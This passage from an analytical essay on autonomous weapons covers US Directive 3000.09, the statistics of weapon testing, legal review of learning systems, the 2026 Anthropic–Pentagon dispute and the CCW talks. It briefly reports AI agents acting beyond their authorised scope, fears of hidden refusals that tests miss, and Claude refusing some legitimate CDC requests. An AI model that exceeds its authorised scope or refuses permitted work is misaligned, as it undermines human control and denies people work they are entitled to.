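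Their criticism of control applies mainly to supervision. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, but Article 36 asked for information, a positive action to start the attack, and accountability. None of these needs a permanent radio link. If the limits in a command are fixed in software that the machine cannot override, meaningful human command is close to setting limits in advance, but if the machine may relax them when the link fails, the commander gives up the only one of the three methods that still works under jamming.

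## Testing and review before use: US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense uses its own standard instead of meaningful human control, and that standard relies heavily on tests and approvals before anyone uses a weapon. The department issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in force since January 2023. A directive is a standing order to the whole department, including the armed services and their commanders. It is binding, but it isn't a law, and nobody outside the department can enforce it.

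Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the 2023 text the first major update since 2012. The policy grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a list of ethical principles for AI, a flow chart and a working group of officials. But according to the experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), it imposed no major new limits. Garamone (2023), in the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also says the core stayed the same.

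### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The directive's central rule is that engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On the Pentagon's reading, a commander can meet this standard by studying an area, choosing a drone, drawing a box on the map and setting a time limit, even if nobody sees the vehicle that the drone later hits. A requirement to approve each strike would also contradict the rest of the directive, which sets out how officials can clear autonomous weapons for use.

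The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called it a flexible term and said that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate as long as officers who spend days planning a strike on a building. But it also means that critics can't prove from the text that a given level of judgment was too low.

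Other provisions are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop the attack or request further input from the operator. The imaginary drone that followed a tank over its boundary into a village would fail this requirement. The directive is therefore closest to the method of setting limits in advance.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the directive's. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

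### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Engineers can build and test early prototypes before the first review.

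At the first review, officials check the design and the plans. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they look for results, including tests under realistic conditions, training that lets operators understand the weapon's limits, and a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings or input data. This last requirement closely matches the problem of distribution shift, but it may be hard to meet, given that three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor their AI project after deployment.

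Many weapons don't need the senior review at all. The table applies the rules to some systems like those in earlier examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | An operator selects the target |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No | Exemption for local defence against objects |
| Device that picks enemy radars by itself and jams them | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
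| Drone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle | Yes | The software selects the target |
| Drone that can wait for approval or attack without it | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
| Program that recommends people for officers to bomb | Probably not | It isn't itself a weapon system |

The fourth row depends on what counts as a target selected by an operator. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank, so a company can't avoid the review by saying that the operator "selected" all tanks of a certain model. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

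The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover a Patriot battery that protects a base in automatic mode. The exemption is based on the assumption that defensive fire at objects is safer. That is often true, but in the Defense Science Board's count for Iraq, two of Patriot's eleven targets were crewed friendly aircraft. An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and a legal review, because the exemptions remove only the senior officials from the process.

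The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for waivers. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality formally remain under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that they were carried out.

### What a clean test record can prove

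The directive requires the services to test hardware and software rigorously, under realistic conditions and against an adaptive enemy, and to look for unanticipated behaviour. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but gives no maximum failure rate. It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

Suppose the department required fewer than one wrongful attack per 10,000 encounters with civilian vehicles. Even at that limit, an army that launched 10,000 drones, each passing 100 civilian vehicles, would make about 100 wrongful attacks.

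If a weapon fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually ask which failure rate would have left only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs. The X-62A made 21 test flights in DARPA's programme. Even if all of them had been flawless trials of one finished agent, which they weren't, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would have been about 13 per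 cent.

A drone's camera can collect 30,000 pictures in an afternoon, so the number may seem easy to reach. But a hundred pictures of one lorry from one flight are not a hundred independent trials. If testers gather $n$ pictures in groups of $m$, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group resemble each other, the pictures are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

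independent trials. With 30,000 pictures in groups of 100 and ρ at 0.5, that is only 594, and the bound is about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

The trials must also match the conditions of use. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in towns, the bound for towns is 1 per cent. Testers who wanted separate evidence for five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day would have 60 combinations to cover, which at 30,000 trials each makes 1.8 million trials. They can run fewer trials by assuming that similar conditions give similar results. This is often true, as with the steady decline that Shaya measured as the viewing angle changed. But the assumption fails for the surprises that testers most want to find.

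Simulation makes 1.8 million trials practical, and the directive calls for such automated testing whenever feasible. The bound then applies only to the simulated world. Testers would still need real flights to check whether the errors in simulation resemble the errors outside it. The best use of a simulator is probably to find the conditions in which a weapon performs badly, so that testers can concentrate the expensive flights on them.

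No number of trials can fully show how a weapon will perform against an enemy. The formula treats each encounter as a random draw from the same conditions, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails and creates them. Testers can imitate this by trying to fool the weapon, and their findings are useful, but if they fail to fool it in a month, an army might still succeed in a year of war.

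### Retraining and the test office

All this evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining changes the parameters, and in the worst case the testers have to start again.

For a model that recognises vehicles in pictures, testers can avoid the worst case. They can store their 30,000 pictures and run the new version on them within hours. If it makes the same decisions as the old version, it has passed the same test. If the two versions differ on 40 vehicles out of 10,000, an analyst could examine all 40 in a morning. But engineers often retrain a model because something has changed, such as the enemy's camouflage, and the old pictures don't show the change. The method also works poorly for an agent that flies an aircraft, because each of its movements changes what it sees next, and the recording no longer matches what it would see.

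Repeated testing has a trap of its own. A version whose true failure rate is one in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials by luck. If developers produce 20 such versions and test each of them on fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

so a test that is strict for one model becomes lenient for a company that keeps trying. If the company reuses the same pictures every time, it may also tune its model to those pictures. The testers should therefore count the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and hold back some material that the developers never see.

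None of the directive's provisions mentions machine learning by name, but several apply to it. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features haven't deteriorated. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. Counting how many of a model's decisions change on a fixed set of pictures would make more sense than counting changed parameters, since retraining may alter every parameter and barely affect the model's behaviour, or alter only a few and affect it greatly.

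The directive also requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon with new data. This is reasonable, because an army that discovers a fault needs to correct it quickly. But it means the same people must make changes quickly and test each one thoroughly. The Ukrainian practice of retraining small models whenever the enemy adapts shows that speed is likely to take priority over thorough testing in wartime.

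Online learning is even harder to test, because there is no finished version. The failure rate $p$ may change with each update, and fifty drones that learn separately end up with fifty different models. The directive allows for further tests of each "new or revised operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has given machine learning as an example of a change that would trigger retesting. If every parameter update counts as a new operating state, online learning in a weapon is practically impossible. If engineers take an operating state to mean something like "searching" or "attacking", the clause doesn't cover these updates, although the general duty to test changes still would. Requiring a frozen model in every armed flight would have removed the ambiguity.

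Much of this falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs a Pentagon test office separate from the services that buy and use the weapons. The office oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, sets rules for collecting data from weapons in service, and decides when a changed weapon needs more trials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts there in 2025, and it is uncertain how much of this work the office can still do. The directive sets no minimum number of staff, so a smaller office could comply fully while examining far fewer weapons.

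### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the Protocol to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the country acquires or modifies.

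A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave distinction and proportionality mostly to the soldier who will fire it. With a drone that chooses its own targets, part of that judgment is in the model, so the lawyer has to decide whether the drone can perform it well enough. The lawyer can't tell this from the model's parameters, so the review depends on the test results and on whether someone has broken them down by surroundings. A review based on one average accuracy figure is close to worthless, but separate error rates for open country and towns could lead to a conditional approval, such as for use against armoured vehicles in open country by day. The words "in some or all circumstances" suit such conditions well.

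During procurement, states specify the role of humans, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance, according to a note by the peace research institute SIPRI that the UN disarmament office UNODA published with the papers of the Geneva talks. If the contract doesn't give the state access to training data and test records, its lawyers may have nothing to review.

For models that change, the usual proposal is to repeat the review. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC told states to re-examine an existing weapon after any modification that altered its function, and the American test of a substantial difference is similar. This works when a new version appears every two years, but not when one appears every two weeks. Reviewers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. For example, they might let engineers add pictures of new camouflage as long as the target types stay the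 same and the rate of wrongful attacks, measured on hidden test material, stays below a stated limit. Any change outside the range would go back to the lawyers. The weakness is that somebody has to notice when a change falls outside the range, and that will usually be the team that made the change and wants to release it.

A weapon that learns during use can't stay within such a range unless something outside the model limits what it may learn. The lawyer would be approving behaviour that doesn't exist yet, and the simplest answer is to refuse approval.

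### Pressure for speed in 2026

The 2023 directive was still current when President Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to issue it, until 3 September. No new text appears to have become public, so it isn't clear that the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 rules.

The memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and directs agencies to test them. The new directive could radically change American policy, according to a law firm's summary in Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline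 Procurement* (2026). That is possible, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the senior review should stay.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved from approval to supervision, in the terms used earlier. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, an unpublished revision from April 2026 says that a human starts each action in today's systems, and foresees systems in which AI starts the action and humans monitor it. This doesn't conflict with the directive, which has allowed for supervised weapons since 2012. The revision also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

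Reviews of counter-drone weapons are getting shorter. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews to be finished within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials should give interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

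A good argument for the memo is that officials ought to count delay as a risk, since a base can lose people to drones while it waits months for permission to use an interceptor. The memo also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and doesn't authorise anyone to break the law, as the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* makes clear. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they defend bases under an operator's supervision.

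The incentives are a problem because an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, while neither summary mentions a similar duty for an official who approves one. The memo also tells officials to rely on test results from other services that face the same threat. This saves time if the test surroundings are similar to those where the system will be used, but otherwise it repeats the mistake of a buyer who chose a mine detector based on its results in Italy and used it in the United States.

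Two days later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The memo that prepares the command calls for a purchasing process that stresses rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with the authority to run operational tests. The services already run many of their own tests, so this would be a smaller change than it may seem, but a command created to supply autonomous weapons has an interest in their passing. That would make the independent office's reviews more important, and the office now has fewer people to do them.

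This suggests that reviewers will have less time for their reviews, though it is not evidence that anyone has bypassed the directive.

### Whether the Pentagon can police itself

The best argument for the American approach is that officers have to obey it. An officer who sends an unapproved autonomous weapon into combat violates an order and can lose their career, while most international statements of principle carry no such penalty. Regional commanders also may not use or modify a weapon in a way that requires approval until they have it. The rules call for evidence about a particular weapon in particular surroundings, so a reviewer can approve a well-tested gun on a ship and reject a poorly tested drone over a town. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would treat both alike. The department can also revise its rules as the technology changes without waiting for other states to agree.

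Critics reply that the department both buys the weapons and judges them. All three officials at each review belong to the department, as do most of their advisers. The service that wants a weapon makes the initial decision on whether to submit it for review, and the working group advises on whether a review is necessary only if a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) asks who is responsible for that decision and calls the whole directive an inadequate response to the risks.

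Secrecy makes the criticism hard to answer. Human Rights Watch cites a Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, seven years after the department created it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official wouldn't comment on individual weapons. There are innocent explanations. The department may have developed nothing that needed the review, or may have classified the results, but outsiders can't tell whether the process is working quietly or going unused.

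The military has a fair reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who reads that a drone fails against vehicles covered with branches will cover its vehicles with them. That doesn't justify hiding how many weapons officials have reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver, because those numbers wouldn't help anyone defeat a drone. Successive defence acts require the department to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days and to send it a report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The department must also notify Congress of any waiver, so members can question it even if the public never hears of it.

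The department can also rewrite its own standard, and the president has told it to. A company that sells software to the Pentagon can't be sure that today's limits will apply to next year's weapons, so it has one reason to seek a promise in the contract. Anthropic wanted such assurances about fully autonomous weapons, according to the AP story in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

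## A developer's refusal: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. This is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were the limits Anthropic wanted to keep. For two years the Pentagon treated neither as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

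### From a contract clause to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

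Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating its product as essential.

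At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Michael's four-page risk memo has a later date, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

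### What Anthropic refused, and why

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) argues that today's most capable general-purpose models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He adds that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops do. He does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, calling partially autonomous ones like those in Ukraine vital and accepting that fully autonomous ones may prove critical. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but says it did not accept.

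Anthropic could claim to know things about its models that its customer did not. In a January email quoted by the District Court, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. But such knowledge seems to justify a warning more than a ban. On Matthias's account of operating manuals, a manufacturer that states clearly what its product can't do passes responsibility to a customer who ignores the statement. To justify a ban, Anthropic also needs the premise that a supplier shares the blame for deaths it can foresee. Amodei relies on this premise when he writes that the company will not "knowingly" provide a product that puts people at risk. Most people would accept it for a seller of faulty brakes, but it is harder to apply when the buyer is an army with its own testers and lawyers.

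The limit was also fairly narrow. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Under that definition, Anthropic's terms would allow a strike if an officer spent 20 seconds approving a target suggested by Claude. His statement lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, and Claude reportedly helped to suggest targets in Iran, where the war began the day after the ban. Anthropic's clause would therefore not have prevented hasty approval, the problem described in the accounts of Lavender.

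### What the Pentagon demanded, and why

The Pentagon's position begins with accountability. A president answers to voters, and the armed forces answer to the president, Congress and the courts, but a company's executives answer to none of these for how a war is fought. If each supplier could set its own rules of war, American policy would depend on which companies had won the contracts. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier refused to let its software help defend a particular ally.

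Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its usage limits. A crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can't make that call. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but a company that grants exceptions decides whether a particular use can go ahead. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

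Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If that is true, Anthropic's clause would have barred little that the military wanted to do, and the two sides were mainly arguing over who had the authority to set the limit. But "human involvement" could mean no more than a commander launching a drone, which Directive 3000.09 allows.

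"Lawful" is therefore a weaker limit than it sounds, especially because the department can rewrite the directive. The democratic argument shows that the government should decide how to use force, but not that a company must help. A buyer who finds a supplier's terms unacceptable ordinarily buys from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The Pentagon had good reason to end the contract, but that reason doesn't justify forbidding a company such as Boeing from using Claude in its civilian business.

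### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One of them, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled that this law covers covert acts, not a company's open argument over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

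The government had changed its explanation during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Claude is a frozen model once deployed on military systems, and that Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. The government then said its real concern was a future version. According to Anthropic's brief, quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government now feared that the company would secretly build in limits before deployment that the Pentagon's tests might miss.

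The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under this act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They found that the department had reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain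 Risk Designation* quotes them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the act at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Hegseth's January order supports this, since it required every AI supplier to accept the term. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which says the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Her account better explains the ban on all business with military contractors, which no contract term required. The D.C. ruling did not cover that ban, so both courts may be right about the measures they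 reviewed.

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the D.C. ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

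### An argument that works for both sides

The fear of a hidden refusal is more reasonable than the government's first claim, about a remote switch. Suppose a new version of Claude, used in a system that defends a base, refuses one military request in 10,000. A single refusal could kill people, but testers who try 1,000 independent requests would miss the problem about nine times out of ten.

The same calculation applies to a model that wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 10,000. If tests can't rule out a rare refusal, they can't rule out a rare wrongful strike either, so the argument against Anthropic is also a reason not to let the model strike on its own. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US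 Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier, whereas Amodei had cited unreliability as a reason to keep a person in the decision. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

### Whether a supplier can limit a weapon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, that its models would run only in the cloud, and that they would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The last commitment resembles Anthropic's limit but is much narrower, because it applies only where human control is already required. Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each strike,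 so the clause adds little to the existing rules. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. Any developer that signed a new contract after his January order presumably agreed to any lawful use, though outsiders can seldom read the contracts to confirm this. Some of these companies' employees were unhappy with this, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic.

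A supplier that does get a limit into its terms still has to enforce it.

| Means | What the supplier can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | Object, sue or stop supplying | It can't see how the military uses the model |
| Cloud-only access | Keep the model off the weapon itself | The model can still choose targets before launch |
| Refusals trained into the model | Prevent some uses without being present | The model may refuse a legitimate request |

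Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual, and the company couldn't see the military's requests, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. Even asking how the military used Claude was risky. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. According to a later declaration, one executive had raised the matter with a software contractor. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

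Cloud-only access is a firmer barrier in one respect. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, so it must search for and attack targets with the software it carries. But the model could have picked the coordinates an hour earlier and sent them to the drone without anyone checking them. The supplier wouldn't know this had happened if the data centre belonged to a classified network it couldn't inspect.

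Refusals apply wherever the model runs, but they depend on the model detecting what it is being used for. An analyst writing a report and a program that will attack every vehicle on the resulting list could both send the question "Which of these vehicles are armoured?" Refusals can also block legitimate users. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

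The D.C. ruling makes refusals legally risky as well. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the court no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They probably overstate the ruling, since the Pentagon must still show a significant risk to its systems. But cautious suppliers will notice that Anthropic lost even though it had disclosed its restrictions.

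### Whether the models are reliable enough

The claim rests on the company's general experience of its models. Neither Amodei's statement nor the facts in the California ruling include an error rate for Claude in choosing targets. During 2026, laboratories reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had acted outside the scope people had authorised. METR (August 2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such case at OpenAI. Reuters (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

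This evidence supports Amodei on reliability. A commander who relies on limits set in advance needs a machine that keeps to them, and laboratories were finding that some of their most capable models did not always do so. The reported cases involved computer tasks, so they don't show how often a model would exceed its limits in a weapon. Still, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to deploy the weapon, and nobody has published a trial in which a general-purpose model selected targets reliably under realistic conditions.

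Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent takes $k$ steps, gets each one right with probability $q$, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the task with probability $q^k$. At 99 per cent per step, an agent that needs 30 steps to gather reports, compare images, choose a target and assign a drone succeeds only 74 per cent of the time. The real figure may be higher because agents can catch some of their own mistakes, but this helps only if they do so before the drone strikes.

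Little of this evidence applies directly to the small recognition models on drones. They only label what the camera sees and don't interpret instructions or operate other software, so they can't exceed their authority the way an agent can. A drone maker therefore can't use the agents' record to estimate a drone's error rate, or assume that progress in language models makes the drone more reliable. The evidence is relevant if an agent directs the drones, for example by choosing the search area or lowering the recognition score required for an attack.

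Amodei's claim was about frontier systems, and Anthropic's refusal can keep only its own models out of weapons. No supplier can withhold the open-source vision software in Ukraine's guidance modules.

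## A rule for weapons that learn: the Geneva talks of 2024 to 2026

One company's terms cover only its own products, so a limit on every manufacturer has to come from states. They have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Their December 2025 draft contained a clause on weapons that change their own mission through machine learning, but the text that 128 states agreed on nine months later did not include it.

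### A group in which every state has a veto

The CCW is a framework with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Its parties decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or never be used. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as states commented on it.

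The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that the other 127 want, even though a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. A government that dislikes a proposed rule could let the others adopt it and stay out. But governments also care about rules they don't join, because a widely accepted rule can make a weapon disreputable, or can come to count as customary law and bind every state. Türkiye was worried enough about this to state for the record that accepting the group's text did not mean recognising "settled rules of customary international law".

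Campaigners blame the consensus rule for years of stalemate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" it. The rule's defenders say that it keeps Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel in the talks, and that a text they have all accepted is worth more than one they ignore. Both sides are right, and the drafts of 2025 and 2026 show what has to be given up for all these states to agree.

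### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as combinations of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its users only damage objects with it.

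The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* objects that no weapon identifies and selects targets entirely by itself. People choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile that the system matches against and set how close a match must be. The article prefers to ask which of these tasks people perform before launch. That question is useful to a weapons lawyer and fits the imaginary drone of the first section, whose labelling team had made many of these choices long before the flight. But the draft's wording is easier to apply when deciding which weapons a rule covers.

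The draft then prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This test does not mention how the weapon works. It also depends on where the weapon is used, so a commander might be allowed to launch a drone over an empty desert but not the same drone over a town.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is the draft's phrase for the human role, and it lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

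- A human within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and this covers changes made "through real-time machine learning".
- The users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
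- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter, and its users restrict it to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. A drone that has lost its radio link could satisfy the fourth with a timer. Most of the list is guidance for states on setting limits in advance, and the third measure is meant to stop the machine from changing those limits.

### What the learning clause leaves out

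The clause has a sound purpose, because a commander who studies an area and judges an attack lawful is judging a particular weapon with particular limits, and that judgement is of little use if the weapon changes before it strikes. The clause would have ruled out the drone that follows a tank over its boundary into a village because it predicts that the commander would approve. It would also have covered an AI agent that directs a group of drones and lowers the recognition score they need to attack.

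It says nothing about frozen models, which can still be wildly unpredictable. Take a model so simple that it has learned one rule, to attack any vehicle longer than 6 metres, because the tanks in its training pictures were longer than that and the cars were shorter. The share of civilian vehicles it wrongly attacks is

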